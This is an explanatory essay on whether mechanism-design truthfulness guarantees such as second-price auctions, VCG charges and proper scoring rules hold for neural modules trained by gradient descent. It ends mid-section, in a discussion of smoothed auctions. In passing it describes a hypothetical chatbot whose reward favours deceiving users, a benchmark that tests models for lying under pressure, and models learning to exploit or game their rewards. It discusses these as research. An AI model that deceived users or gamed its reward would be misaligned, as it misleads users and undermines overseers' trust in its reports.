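# Do incentive-compatibility guarantees mean anything for learned components without preferences?

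## What does an incentive-compatibility guarantee promise?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that will bring it about. For example, a government may want to build a bridge only if its citizens value it at more than it costs, or a seller may want an item to go to whoever values it most. Only the citizens and buyers know these values, and they may gain by misreporting them. The designer therefore looks for rules under which nobody does better by lying than by telling the truth. An incentive-compatibility guarantee is a proof that a given set of rules has this property.

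Economists developed the theory of incentive compatibility for people and firms. Computer scientists have since applied it to systems with several trained parts that must choose which part to rely on. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes a system in which small modules bid at every step for the right to act next. The system uses an auction in which honest bidding is the best policy, by a theorem from 1961. But the proof assumes that bidders maximize a utility, and a module trained by gradient descent may have no preferences. Whether the guarantee means anything for such a component, which could be a subnetwork or a whole language model working as one agent among several, depends first on exactly what the theorem establishes.

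### Types, reports and payoffs

A mechanism is a rule that takes reports from several participants and determines an outcome and each participant's payment. Each participant has a type, which is the private information the mechanism asks for, such as a value or a belief. In an auction, the type is what the item is worth to the bidder, and the report is the bid. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, measures how well a participant fares by the value of the outcome to it minus its payment. This difference is the payoff. A bidder who wins an item worth 10 to them and pays 8 has a payoff of 2, and a bidder who loses and pays nothing has a payoff of 0.

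A participant's best report usually depends on what the others do. Game theorists describe such situations with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) derives an equilibrium for the ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If there are N bidders, and each draws its value uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then in equilibrium each bids (N − 1)/N times its value. That is half the value with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. Bidders therefore don't bid their true values, and they can't work out how much lower to bid without some idea of who their rivals are and how they behave.

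Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, or DSIC, removes that dependence. A mechanism is DSIC if truthful reporting gives each participant a payoff at least as high as any other report would, whatever the others report. Write u(r; t, s) for the payoff of a participant of type t that reports r while the others report s. The condition is then

u(t; t, s) ≥ u(r; t, s) for every t, r and s.

This holds even if the other bidders are dishonest or bid foolishly. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) train neural networks to serve as auctions. They measure departures from this condition as regret, the most a bidder could gain by switching from its true value to the best misreport while the other bids stay the same. If any combination of values can occur, an auction is DSIC when every bidder's expected regret is zero.

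Nisan shows that considering only mechanisms in which participants truthfully report their types loses no generality. If each participant has a dominant strategy in some other mechanism, a designer can build a second one that asks for types and plays those strategies on the participants' behalf. Truth-telling is dominant in the second mechanism, and the result is the same. Ruling out payments, however, does limit what a designer can achieve. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when three or more outcomes are possible and participants may rank them in any order, the only incentive-compatible rules without payments that can produce every outcome are those that always choose one particular participant's favorite.

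### The second-price auction

Suppose a seller wants one item to go to the bidder who values it most. Everyone will overstate what the item is worth to them if the winner gets it free, and understate it if the winner pays their own bid. Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder win and pay the second-highest bid.

To see why truthful bidding is then a dominant strategy, suppose one bidder has value w, and let p be the highest of the other bids, whatever its amount.

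- If w is above p, the truthful bid wins and yields w − p, which is positive. Any other bid above p also wins, at the same price. A bid below p loses and yields 0.
- If w is below p, the truthful bid loses and yields 0, and so does any other bid below p. A bid above p wins, but the bidder then pays p for something worth only w, which is a loss.
- If w equals p, winning and losing both yield 0, so the bid makes no difference.

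The argument depends on the winner's own bid never setting the price, but small changes to the pricing rule can still break it. Vickrey found that if the winner paid the third-highest bid, bidders would bid above their values, because an overbid is profitable when one rival bids above the bidder's value and the rest bid below it.

The guarantee is weak in the technical sense that a truthful report does at least as well as any other, but often no better. A bidder with value 10 whose strongest rival bids 8 earns 2 by bidding 10, and also earns 2 by bidding 9 or 500. Vickrey allowed for such ties when he described a related scheme for a public marketing agency, writing that misrepresentation would carry a risk of loss "or at least offer no prospect of gain". Strict incentive compatibility requires the truthful report to do better than every other report.

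The second-price auction's guarantee is not strict, because other bids can tie with the truthful one. But every bid other than the true value does worse than the truth against some rival bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 misses a profit by bidding 7 when the strongest rival bids 9, and buys at a loss by bidding 13 when the strongest rival bids 12. This is why Chang and colleagues can call truthful bidding the unique dominant strategy. Ties do little harm when a bidder works out that truthful bidding is best, since it has no motive to bid anything else. They matter more for a module in training, because the payoff has no slope to follow where bids tie.

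### Groves payments and the Clarke charge

Vickrey's single-item auction is one case of a wider construction. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) studied a company head who must allocate resources based on messages from the managers of separate units. A manager who keeps only their own unit's profit may gain by sending false information. Groves's remedy was to give each manager their unit's profit plus the profits the head expects from all the other units, given the messages, minus a constant. Each manager's total then rises and falls with the whole company's expected profit.

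In general form, suppose that the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. For one participant, let v(a) be its true value for outcome a, and let R(a) be the sum of the values that the others report for a. A Groves payment hands the participant R(a) − h, where h may depend on the others' reports but never on its own. Its payoff is

v(a) + R(a) − h.

The participant's report can affect its payoff only through the choice of a. If the participant reports truthfully, the mechanism picks the outcome that maximizes v(a) + R(a), which also maximizes the payoff. A false report makes the mechanism maximize something else, which can at best lead to an equally good outcome. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, and Nisan proves the theorem this way. Groves's own theorem established only that honest messages are best for each manager provided that the others also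 send honest messages and decide well, which is a Nash equilibrium.

With h at zero, the mechanism pays out large sums. The best-known alternative goes back to Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, who split each person's contribution into a variable part and a fixed part that the person's own report cannot alter. In the modern version, h is the highest total that the others could have reached in the participant's absence. The participant then pays

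(the others' best possible total) − R(a),

which is the loss that its presence causes to everybody else. Economists call this the Clarke pivot charge, and they call the whole family, for any permitted h, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or VCG mechanisms. The pivot charge is never negative. If no outcome has a negative value for anyone, a truthful participant never ends up with a negative payoff either. For a single item the charge comes out as the second-highest bid, which is Vickrey's price.

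In a small example, a system must choose between options A and B based on reports from three modules. Option A is worth 5 to module 1 and nothing to the others. Option B is worth 3 to module 2, 4 to module 3, and nothing to module 1. If all three report truthfully, B wins by 7 to 5.

| Module | Own value of A | Own value of B | Others' total for A | Others' total for B | Charge | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
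| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Module 1 pays nothing, because B would still have won without it. Without module 2, option A would have won by 5 to 4, so module 2 pays the difference of 1. Without module 3, A would have won by 5 to 3, so module 3 pays 2.

If module 1 overstates its value for A as 8, option A wins by 8 to 7. Module 1 then pays 7, the value the other two modules lose, for an outcome worth 5 to it, so its payoff drops from 0 to −2. Understating doesn't help either. Module 3 pays 2 for any report above 2, so a lower report can't reduce its payment, and if it reports less than 2, it loses option B and its payoff of 2. Truthful reporting is again tied with other reports, since module 1 could have reported any number below 7 and got the same result.

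*A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explains the charge using a three-voter example with the same structure. It also points out that the money must be given to outsiders or wasted, because sharing it among the voters would give them a new reason to misreport. This may not be a problem in a machine-learning system, where the "payment" can be a subtraction from a score. Groves had already remarked that compensation in his model is easier to read as a "success indicator" than as money. Such a score is a component's assigned payoff, the number the designer gives it for training or selection, whether or not the component represents that number.

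### Proper scoring rules

Often the private information is a belief, such as the probability that an answer is correct. A designer can then replace the auction with a scoring rule, which assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its actual belief, and strictly proper if no other report earns that score. A proper scoring rule is therefore incentive compatible for a single participant, and a strictly proper one is strictly incentive compatible.

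The oldest example comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing methods of marking tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed to mark them by their squared error. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and a forecast probability q, the Brier score with higher values as better is

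S(q, y) = −(q − y)².

Brier's own version sums the squared errors over all categories, and lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the one-term version, where lower is also better, and note that both lower-is-better and higher-is-better conventions are in use.

Suppose that the forecaster believes the probability to be b. The expected score of a forecast q is then −b(1 − q)² − (1 − b)q², which rearranges to

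−(q − b)² − b(1 − b).

The second term does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero when q equals b and negative otherwise, so only the honest report maximizes the expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of −0.21 for reporting 70%, −0.25 for 90%, and −0.30 for 100%.

Reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. A rule that scores a forecast by the probability it assigned to what happened would give the same forecaster 0.58 on average for an honest 70% and 0.70 for a claim of certainty. Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast, so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfection. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

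### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proofs for the second-price auction and the VCG mechanism are short, and nobody disputes them. They do rest on several conditions.

- The participant has a type before it reports, and the type stays put. Making the report does not change what the outcome is worth to it.
- The payoff counts the payment, unit for unit. Tideman and Tullock note that people can violate this condition because paying makes them poorer. Someone might give $22 to have B instead of C and $32 to have A instead of B, but only $50, and not the full $54, to have A instead of C.
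- The participant picks the report with the highest payoff. Dütting and colleagues state this outright as an assumption about bidders. Groves observed in a footnote that economic theory has a producer leap at a single extra penny, and he left the strength of an incentive outside his analysis.
- There are no side deals. Vickrey assumed the absence of collusion, and Tideman and Tullock conceded that suitably designed coalitions can exploit the Clarke charge.
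- The report has no effect outside the mechanism.

Vickrey's paper illustrates the last condition with two identical items sold one after the other under the second-price rule to N bidders who each want only one. Honest bidding would be the best strategy in either sale alone, but in the sequence, bidders do better to bid below their value in the first sale. A bidder who loses the first sale can still win the second, so it is not worth winning the first at a price close to full value. With values spread evenly as before, the equilibrium bid in the first sale is (N − 2)/(N − 1) times the value, or half the value with three bidders.

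When the conditions hold, the theorem establishes an inequality between payoffs, but it doesn't explain how a participant arrives at its report. Suppose a random-number generator is assigned a value of 10 and entered in a second-price auction. No bid gives it a higher payoff than bidding 10, whatever its rivals do, but this has no effect on the numbers it generates. Economists link payoffs to reports by assuming that people and firms choose rationally, whereas for a learned component the training procedure has to create that link.

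### How training changes a module

A neural module is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent adjusts them to reduce a loss, a formula that measures how bad the module's outputs are on a batch of examples. For a module that forecasts yes-or-no events, the loss could be the squared error (q − y)². The training program computes, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. These rates form the gradient. The program then moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction: new θ = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Repeating this many times usually lowers the loss. A strictly proper score works well as a loss because its expected value is lowest exactly where the model matches the data, which has nothing to do with honesty. As Waghmare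 and Ziegel explain, the minimum is there because the inequality that defines propriety still holds when the distribution of the data replaces the forecaster's belief.

Some scores do not vary smoothly with the output. In an auction, the payoff jumps when a bid passes the strongest rival's, and the module's designer may have no formula for how the rivals bid. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning can still train the module. The module outputs probabilities for its possible actions, the system draws one action from them, and the environment returns a reward, which for a bidding module can be its payoff in the auction. The training program then adjusts the parameters θ to make the chosen action more probable if the reward was above some baseline, and less probable if it was below: new θ = θ + η(reward − baseline)∇log π(action), where η is the learning rate and π(action) is the probability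 that the module gave to the action. As in gradient descent, the training program does this arithmetic outside the module. The loss or reward sets the direction and size of the change to the parameters, but the module need not receive it as an input or represent it. Such training can produce a module that bids well and contains nothing like a wish to win, or one that does represent a goal, because the update rule depends only on outputs and scores and does not specify how the module produces its outputs.

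## What counts as a misreport by a component that wants nothing?

A misreport is a report that differs from the reporter's type, so nobody can identify one without knowing the type. Economists assume that an item has some value to a person before they bid on it, but a neural module that outputs a bid of 7 may have no such value. If an observer inferred the value from the bid, on the grounds that a rational bidder in a second-price auction bids its value, every bid would be truthful by construction, whether it was 7 or 300. The type therefore has to come from something other than the report, and the possible sources depend on whether the component stands in for people with preferences, has only a score from its designer, or holds information without any stake in reporting it.

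### Components that stand in for people

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of fine-tuning a single language model. Each group tells the provider how many members it has and supplies a reward model, a function that scores possible responses by how much the group likes them. The provider trains the language model to maximize the groups' total expected reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

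Here the type is the group's actual preferences and size. Both exist regardless of what the group submits, and an outsider could check them by surveying and counting the members. The group tells the truth or lies, and the reward model is only its message.

Without payments, a group usually gains by lying about its values. Suppose the only possible responses are A and B, and the original model gives each half the time. Two groups have one member each. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 has the opposite values. Under a standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a weight of 1), honest reports cancel out, so the trained model still gives each response half the time, which is worth 0.75 to group 1. If group 1 instead reports that it values B at 0, the trained model gives A 62% of the time, which is worth 0.81 to group 1 under its true values.

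Sun and colleagues restore truthfulness with a version of the Clarke charge that includes the training penalty in total welfare. In the example, lying raises group 1's charge from 0.03 to 0.12, so its payoff falls from 0.72 to 0.69. They also prove that if noise distorts each reward score by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

The researchers tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small open language model, with pairs of reward models such as harmlessness and humor. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but the charge outweighed the gain, and truthful reports had the highest payoff in every setting. The researchers set each exaggeration by hand, so the experiment confirms how the payoffs compare but doesn't show what real groups would do.

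DSIC has its ordinary economic meaning in this case because there are people who can act on it. It covers only the report that reaches the mechanism, so a person may still gain by misinforming a software agent that bids for them.

### Components with only an assigned payoff

Each bidding module that Chang and colleagues built has only a score and doesn't bid on anyone's behalf. The score is the credit the designer gives the module for acting, minus the price it paid. That credit can serve as the module's type, the true value its bid is supposed to report. The designer can measure it without looking at the bid by making the module win many times in the same situation and averaging the credit it earns. If the average is 10, a bid of 7 is a misreport, even if nothing inside the module corresponds to valuing the win at 10.

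Under DSIC, then, a bid of 10 would give the module at least as high an expected assigned payoff as any other bid, whatever the other modules bid. This is a fact about the scoring formula, as it was for the random-number generator entered in an auction.

This fact is easily mistaken for evidence of a motive. The research note *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents* describes a hypothetical case in which several chatbots jointly control a conversation with a user. Developers have trained each chatbot on a different private reward function, one of which may reward deceiving the user. The note leaves open whether a bidding process like VCG could make it rational for each chatbot to reveal its true Q-values, meaning the total future reward it can expect from each possible next action.

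The Q-values are well defined as assigned payoffs, because anyone who has the reward function can estimate them by continuing the conversation many times from each action. But the note moves from agents "trained to optimise" a reward function to an agent that "wants to optimise" it. If training has produced a chatbot with some other goal, a mechanism that rewards honesty under the original reward function gives that chatbot no reason to be honest.

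### Components with information but no stake

A component may also have a belief, or at least information, but no payoff that depends on reporting it. Its type is then the belief, and there are two main ways to measure it.

One way to identify a misreport is to elicit the belief separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this by asking a language model about a fact under a neutral prompt, then under a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. Other language models convert both answers into positions on the same proposition, and further questions check that the model holds the belief consistently. The model counts as honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief, and as accurate if its belief matches the facts. A model that wrongly believes the Great Wall of China was built mainly as a symbol, and repeats this under pressure, is therefore honest but inaccurate. The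 method's weakness is that the neutral answer is also a report, so a model that gave the same false answer under both prompts would pass unless the consistency checks caught it.

Another way to identify a misreport is to compare the module's output with information in its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from these numbers. If a probe correctly predicts from a module's activations that a scan contains a tumor, but the module outputs "no tumor", the output contradicts information in the module. The probe's success does not show that the module uses this information, so "belief" may be too strong a word for it.

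DSIC does not apply to a component without preferences, because its inequality compares payoffs and the component has none. The designer can supply a payoff by attaching a proper scoring rule, but must then decide whether to calculate expected scores from the probabilities the component encodes or from actual frequencies. Suppose a module's activations encode a 70% chance of rain on days when it rains 90% of the time. Reporting 70% has a better expected Brier score than reporting 90% under the encoded belief, but under the actual frequency 90% is better, with −0.09 against −0.13. Training scores reports only against outcomes, so it favors reporting 90%.

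### Incentives without desires

Talk of a module's incentives sounds like talk of its wishes, but incentives can be defined without them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent a system as a diagram of causes and effects that includes a decision and a utility. A policy is a rule for making the decision from what the system observes, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. They define two kinds of incentive:

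- There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it, so that changing the variable would sometimes change the decision.
- There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the decision can affect expected utility by way of that variable.

In their example of a response incentive, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects later grades, while gender has no effect on grades. There is a response incentive on race, even though race is not one of the predictor's inputs, and none on gender. The incentive on race does not imply that the predictor wants to discriminate.

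The same definition separates weak from strict guarantees. Suppose a module's value for an item is either 9 or 10 and its strongest rival always bids 8. A module that bids 500 every time does as well as a truthful one, so there is no response incentive on the value. If the value is instead either 6 or 10, every optimal policy loses at 6 and wins at 10. The bid therefore has to depend on the value, but bidding 7 and 9 works as well as bidding 6 and 10. Under a strictly proper score, by contrast, the only optimal policy is to report the belief itself.

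These definitions describe optimal policies, and a trained module may not have one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

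By this test, a reinforcement-learning policy is generally not an agent once training has ended, but the policy and its training process together are. Suppose the operators of a bidding module move it from a second-price auction to one in which the winner pays its own bid. If they have stopped training the module, it keeps bidding as before. If they are still training it and its bids fall, the training caused the change. A language model that read the new rules in its prompt and immediately lowered its bid would pass the test by itself.

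The method can also find several agents inside one system. In actor-critic training, one module (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward for each. Kenton and colleagues assign the actor a utility equal to the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic a utility that falls as the squared error of that prediction grows. The method identifies two agents with different utilities. It fails when agents share a utility, as when a robot assists a human and both have the same payoff, because it treats all their decisions as one agent's. It would fail in the same way for modules trained on one shared loss.

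A more direct approach would be to find out what a module's goals are, if it has any. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of this is possible. The same behavior can fit several goals. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting some, so aimless wandering fits the goal as well as a determined search. Probing activations doesn't avoid the problem, since researchers must still decide which goals to distinguish. The objection also affects the causal definitions, which depend on the modeler's choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. It is weaker against an assigned payoff, because the designer wrote the formula and doesn't need to infer it.

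Even with a known payoff, an incentive may not affect what a module learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would improve performance. It is "revealed" to a learner that would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" by a learner that does it. In one of their tests, an inaccurate prediction made later predictions easier. Predictors trained only by ordinary gradient training did not learn to exploit this, but they could learn to when an additional training loop periodically replaced the worst predictors with copies of the best. The performance measure was the same in both versions, so the payoff formula alone could not have shown which incentives would affect what the predictors learned.

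A useful definition therefore has to mention both the payoff and the training. A component has a de facto incentive to behave in some way if its training process tends to strengthen that behavior because the behavior raises the assigned payoff. The component need not want anything. The word "because" excludes side effects, such as a change to shared parameters that improves one behavior and happens to strengthen another. Following Kenton and colleagues' test, one could change the scoring so that the behavior no longer raises the payoff, retrain the component, and see whether the tendency disappears.

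### Misreports that a component can find

Training cannot strengthen a profitable misreport that it never finds. Economists have faced a similar issue with people, who may be unable to work out their best lie. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) studies auctions of many items in which bidders value combinations. Finding the best allocation is computationally intractable in general, so a practical system uses an algorithm that finds a reasonably good one. VCG payments then generally stop guaranteeing truthfulness. A bidder's payoff still rises with total welfare, but a lie may now raise that welfare by steering the algorithm to a better allocation. For example, a bidder who values two items at $3 million together and $1 million each on their own might notice that the algorithm finds a better allocation if they claim to have no use for a single item.

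Their remedy lets each participant submit an "appeal" with its report. The appeal is a small program that proposes a different input to the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the input each appeal proposes, then picks the best allocation according to the original reports. A participant who suspects that a lie would help can report truthfully and use its appeal to test the lie.

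Nisan and Ronen weaken the idea of a dominant strategy to explain why people would then be truthful. They represent a participant's knowledge as a revision function, which gives the action the participant would switch to if it knew what the others were doing. The function is blank wherever the participant knows of nothing better. An action is feasibly dominant if no switch in the revision function would raise the participant's payoff. In a contest between chess programs, for example, Alice's program is feasibly dominant if she doesn't know of any program Bob might enter against which a different program would do better than hers. Nisan and Ronen prove that a truthful, feasibly dominant action exists for participants who study only the allocation algorithm and not the others' appeals, if the appeals have enough computing time.

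A module with no awareness has no revision function, but its training procedure can play a similar role, since it tries some alternative reports and never reaches others. A truthful report is feasibly dominant relative to that search if no alternative it tries scores higher. This guarantee is weaker than DSIC and may stop holding, because longer training or a wider search may find a misreport that scores higher.

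### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Critics argue that a trained network does not, in general, aim at reward, although textbooks often describe a reinforcement-learning agent as trying to maximize it. Policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these need not refer to reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot grab when trash appears in the middle of its view. Rewarding the robot for clearing up trash would strengthen this circuit without creating any interest in the reward signal.

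The critics add that selecting for one thing doesn't produce a desire for it. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly pursue food, company and other things that used to go along with it. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the policy with the highest reward, but they typically assume that it tries every action often enough, which is unrealistic for a large system. The objection is weaker for language models because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen reasoning that aims at reward.

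The theorem can still describe what training selects, even if the critics are right that it is a mistake to say truthful bidding is in a module's interest. *The behavioral selection model* treats a network as a collection of patterns that gain influence when the behavior they cause is rewarded, whatever the motive. Suppose the truthful bid is 10, and one pattern bids 10 because it calculates expected profit while another bids 10 because a certain feature appears in the input. Both earn the same payoff, and under a DSIC mechanism no pattern that misreports can earn more against the same rivals.

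This reply has limits. When several bids earn the same payoff, training on payoff doesn't favor the truthful one, and the outcome depends on where training started and which patterns the network learns most easily. Training also can't reward behavior that never occurs. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many language models don't learn certain ways of gaming their rewards during reinforcement learning because they never happened to explore them.

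Motives also matter again once conditions change. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasizes that patterns with identical behavior in training can behave very differently afterwards. A person who understands the second-price auction will bid truthfully on items they have never seen, but a module that bids correctly because of a feature in its training data may fail when that feature no longer tracks the value.

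### Signals with no fixed meaning

So far, the meaning of each report has been clear, even where the type was hard to measure. A bid of 7 means 7 because the auction's rules compare it with other bids as a 7. When two modules learn to communicate by training together, no such rule fixes what their messages mean.

Suppose that a sender sees whether it is raining, which happens half the time, and transmits either 0 or 1. A receiver sees only the signal and decides whether to take an umbrella. Both modules score 1 if the umbrella matches the weather and 0 otherwise. Two codes work perfectly:

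| Code | Signal for rain | Signal for dry weather | Receiver takes an umbrella on | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To see how training chooses between them, let p be the probability that the sender follows the first code, and q the probability that the receiver does. In each round, each module follows the second code if it doesn't follow the first. They succeed when they use the same code, so the expected score is

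pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The slope of this score is 2q − 1 with respect to p, and 2p − 1 with respect to q. If both probabilities start at one half, both slopes are zero and neither code is favored. Training pushes both probabilities up towards the first code if they start slightly above one half, and down towards the second if they start slightly below. The modules' random initial parameters can therefore determine whether 1 comes to mean "rain" or "dry".

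A sender that transmits 0 in the rain misreports under the first code but reports correctly under the second. If an engineer pairs a sender trained on the first code with a receiver trained on the second, the umbrella decision will be wrong every time, even though each module uses its own code correctly. In larger networks too, relabeling the sender's signals and changing the receiver to match leaves every decision and every score the same, so the shared score cannot show which labeling is truthful.

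A designer can give the signals a meaning by freezing the receiver and recording how it responds to each one. The sender then misreports if, when it is raining, it sends the signal that this receiver treats as "dry", but this standard lasts only as long as the receiver stays the same. For a lasting standard, the designer can score the signal against the weather. If the sender has to output a number between 0 and 1, and the designer scores it as the probability of rain using a strictly proper scoring rule, then 0.7 means a 70% chance of rain, however the receiver responds to it.

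## Does gradient training push a component towards the truthful report?

DSIC means that no other report has a higher payoff than the truthful one. Gradient training changes a module's report in small steps, and the direction of each step depends on whether a slight change in the report raises or lowers the payoff. Whether training leads to the truthful report therefore depends on the slope of the payoff at the reports along the way.

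### The slope of the expected payoff

Take a module with value v in a second-price auction, and let f be the probability density of the highest rival bid. If the module raises its bid from b to b + d, for some tiny d, the result changes only when the highest rival bid lies between the two. This happens with a probability of about f(b)d. The module then wins an auction that it would have lost, pays about b, and gains v − b. The expected payoff U(b) therefore has the slope

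U′(b) = (v − b)f(b).

The slope is positive when the bid is below v and negative when it is above v, so training pushes the bid towards the truthful one wherever rivals sometimes bid. Suppose the highest rival bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so f is 1 throughout that range. A module with value 0.6 then earns 0.18 on average by bidding 0.6, 0.175 by bidding 0.5, and 0.135 by bidding 0.9. The payoff is nearly flat around the truthful bid, and missing that bid by 0.1 lowers the payoff by less than 3%.

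If the winner pays its own bid, a higher bid also raises the price in every auction the module was already winning. The slope becomes (v − b)f(b) − F(b), where F(b) is the probability of winning. Against the same rivals, the module with value 0.6 now settles at 0.3, and different rivals would move it elsewhere, which complicates the designer's work. In *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to serve as such auctions, and they have to track how the bidders' equilibrium shifts with every change to the rules. In the second-price auction, f affects the strength of the push but not where it reverses.

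That point stays the same even when the rivals are also training and f changes. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for whole bid functions, which give a bid for every possible value. Whatever functions the module and its rivals currently use, the gradient of the module's payoff never points away from truthful bidding. Mathematicians call this the Minty condition, and the equilibrium of the first-price auction does not satisfy it. The proof assumes that all bidders draw their values from the same distribution and bids start at 0 and rise steadily with value, so the rivals' bids always cover a range.

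Without such a range, the slope can be zero. Suppose the only rival always bids 0.3. A module with value 0.6 then earns 0.3 from any bid above 0.3 and nothing from any bid below it. The slope is zero at 0.9, so gradient training doesn't move a bid that starts there towards 0.6. The slope is also zero for a module that bids far above all its rivals, even if their bids vary.

The formula also treats each value separately, whereas a module uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a module can only make one fixed bid. Half the items are worth 0.2 to it and half are worth 0.8, and the highest rival bid is again uniform. The average slope is 0.5 − b, so training moves the bid to 0.5, which matches neither value. DSIC still holds, because truthful bids would earn more on both kinds of item, but no setting of the module's parameters produces them.

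### Getting a signal from a single auction

The slope discussed so far is that of the expected payoff, which a training program usually can't calculate. It uses individual auctions instead, each with one draw of the rival bids. If the highest rival bid is p, the payoff is 0 for every bid below p and v − p for every bid above it. The slope of this step function is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined.

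A program that differentiates each auction's payoff and averages the results will therefore get zero, however many auctions it averages. The true slope comes entirely from the steps, which differentiation misses. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, describe a worse failure in the first-price auction, where the derivative is 0 for a losing bid and −1 for a winning one, because the winner pays its own bid. Training on these derivatives soon drives every bid to zero.

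Random bidding restores the signal. With policy-gradient training, the module can output the mean m of a bell curve with standard deviation s, from which the system draws the bid b. The usual update then becomes

new m = m + η(payoff − baseline)(b − m)/s².

The program needs only the payoff itself, so the step in the payoff doesn't matter. If the highest rival bid is uniform over the range of the draws, the average slope is v − m, and the mean settles at v, the truthful bid. When rivals bid more often above v than below it, the mean settles slightly below v, because the module's draws above v then lose more than its draws below v. This error shrinks as s shrinks.

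Randomness in the module's bids can't supply information that the rivals' bids don't, however. Suppose again that the rival always bids 0.3, and that the module has a value of 0.6 and bids with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the module's mean bid is 0.25, about 31% of its draws win, and the slope with respect to the mean is about 1.06. The slope is only 0.013 at a mean of 0.6 and practically zero at 0.8. Because it never turns negative, training raises the module's mean bid until it reliably beats this rival, then leaves the mean about where it is, whether or not that is near the true value.

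Kohring and colleagues found that the variance of the policy-gradient estimate rose rapidly as the bids became less random. They compared policy gradients with evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes the network's parameters instead of its bids and moves the parameters towards the changes that raised the average payoff. In a second-price auction of one item, with values uniform between 0 and 1, the typical gap between bid and value after 2,000 updates was 0.028 for policy gradients and 0.012 for evolution strategies. With eight separate items for sale at once, the gaps grew to 0.320 and 0.214.

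The single-item bids were close to truthful, but the researchers had first trained every network for 50 steps to bid its value, to avoid bad starting points. The experiment therefore shows that training can keep a module's bids close to truthful, but it is weaker evidence that training would make them truthful if they started far off. Bichler and colleagues give some evidence that it would, in a much simpler setting with two bidders whose bid functions consist of two straight lines. They calculated the gradients of the expected payoff directly, and following them led to truthful bidding from every starting point they examined.

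### How smoothing can break truthfulness

Another way to remove the step is to give each module a chance of winning, or a share of the item, that rises smoothly with its bid, instead of giving the whole item to the highest bidder. The program can then differentiate the payoff directly. But the payment rule has to change to match, or the smoothed auction will reward misreports.

Suppose that the rival bids 0.5 and the module wins with probability

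x(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b − 0.5)/T)),

where T is a "temperature" that controls the smoothing, here 0.1. It seems natural to charge the module the rival's bid times its chance of winning, or 0.5x(b), since that is the second price on average. The payoff is then (v − 0.5)x(b), and its slope is (v − 0.5)x′(b). The sign no longer depends on the bid. A module with value 0.6 gains by bidding ever higher, because each additional bit of probability is worth 0.6 per unit to it and costs only 0.5. A module with value 0.4 gains by bidding ever lower.

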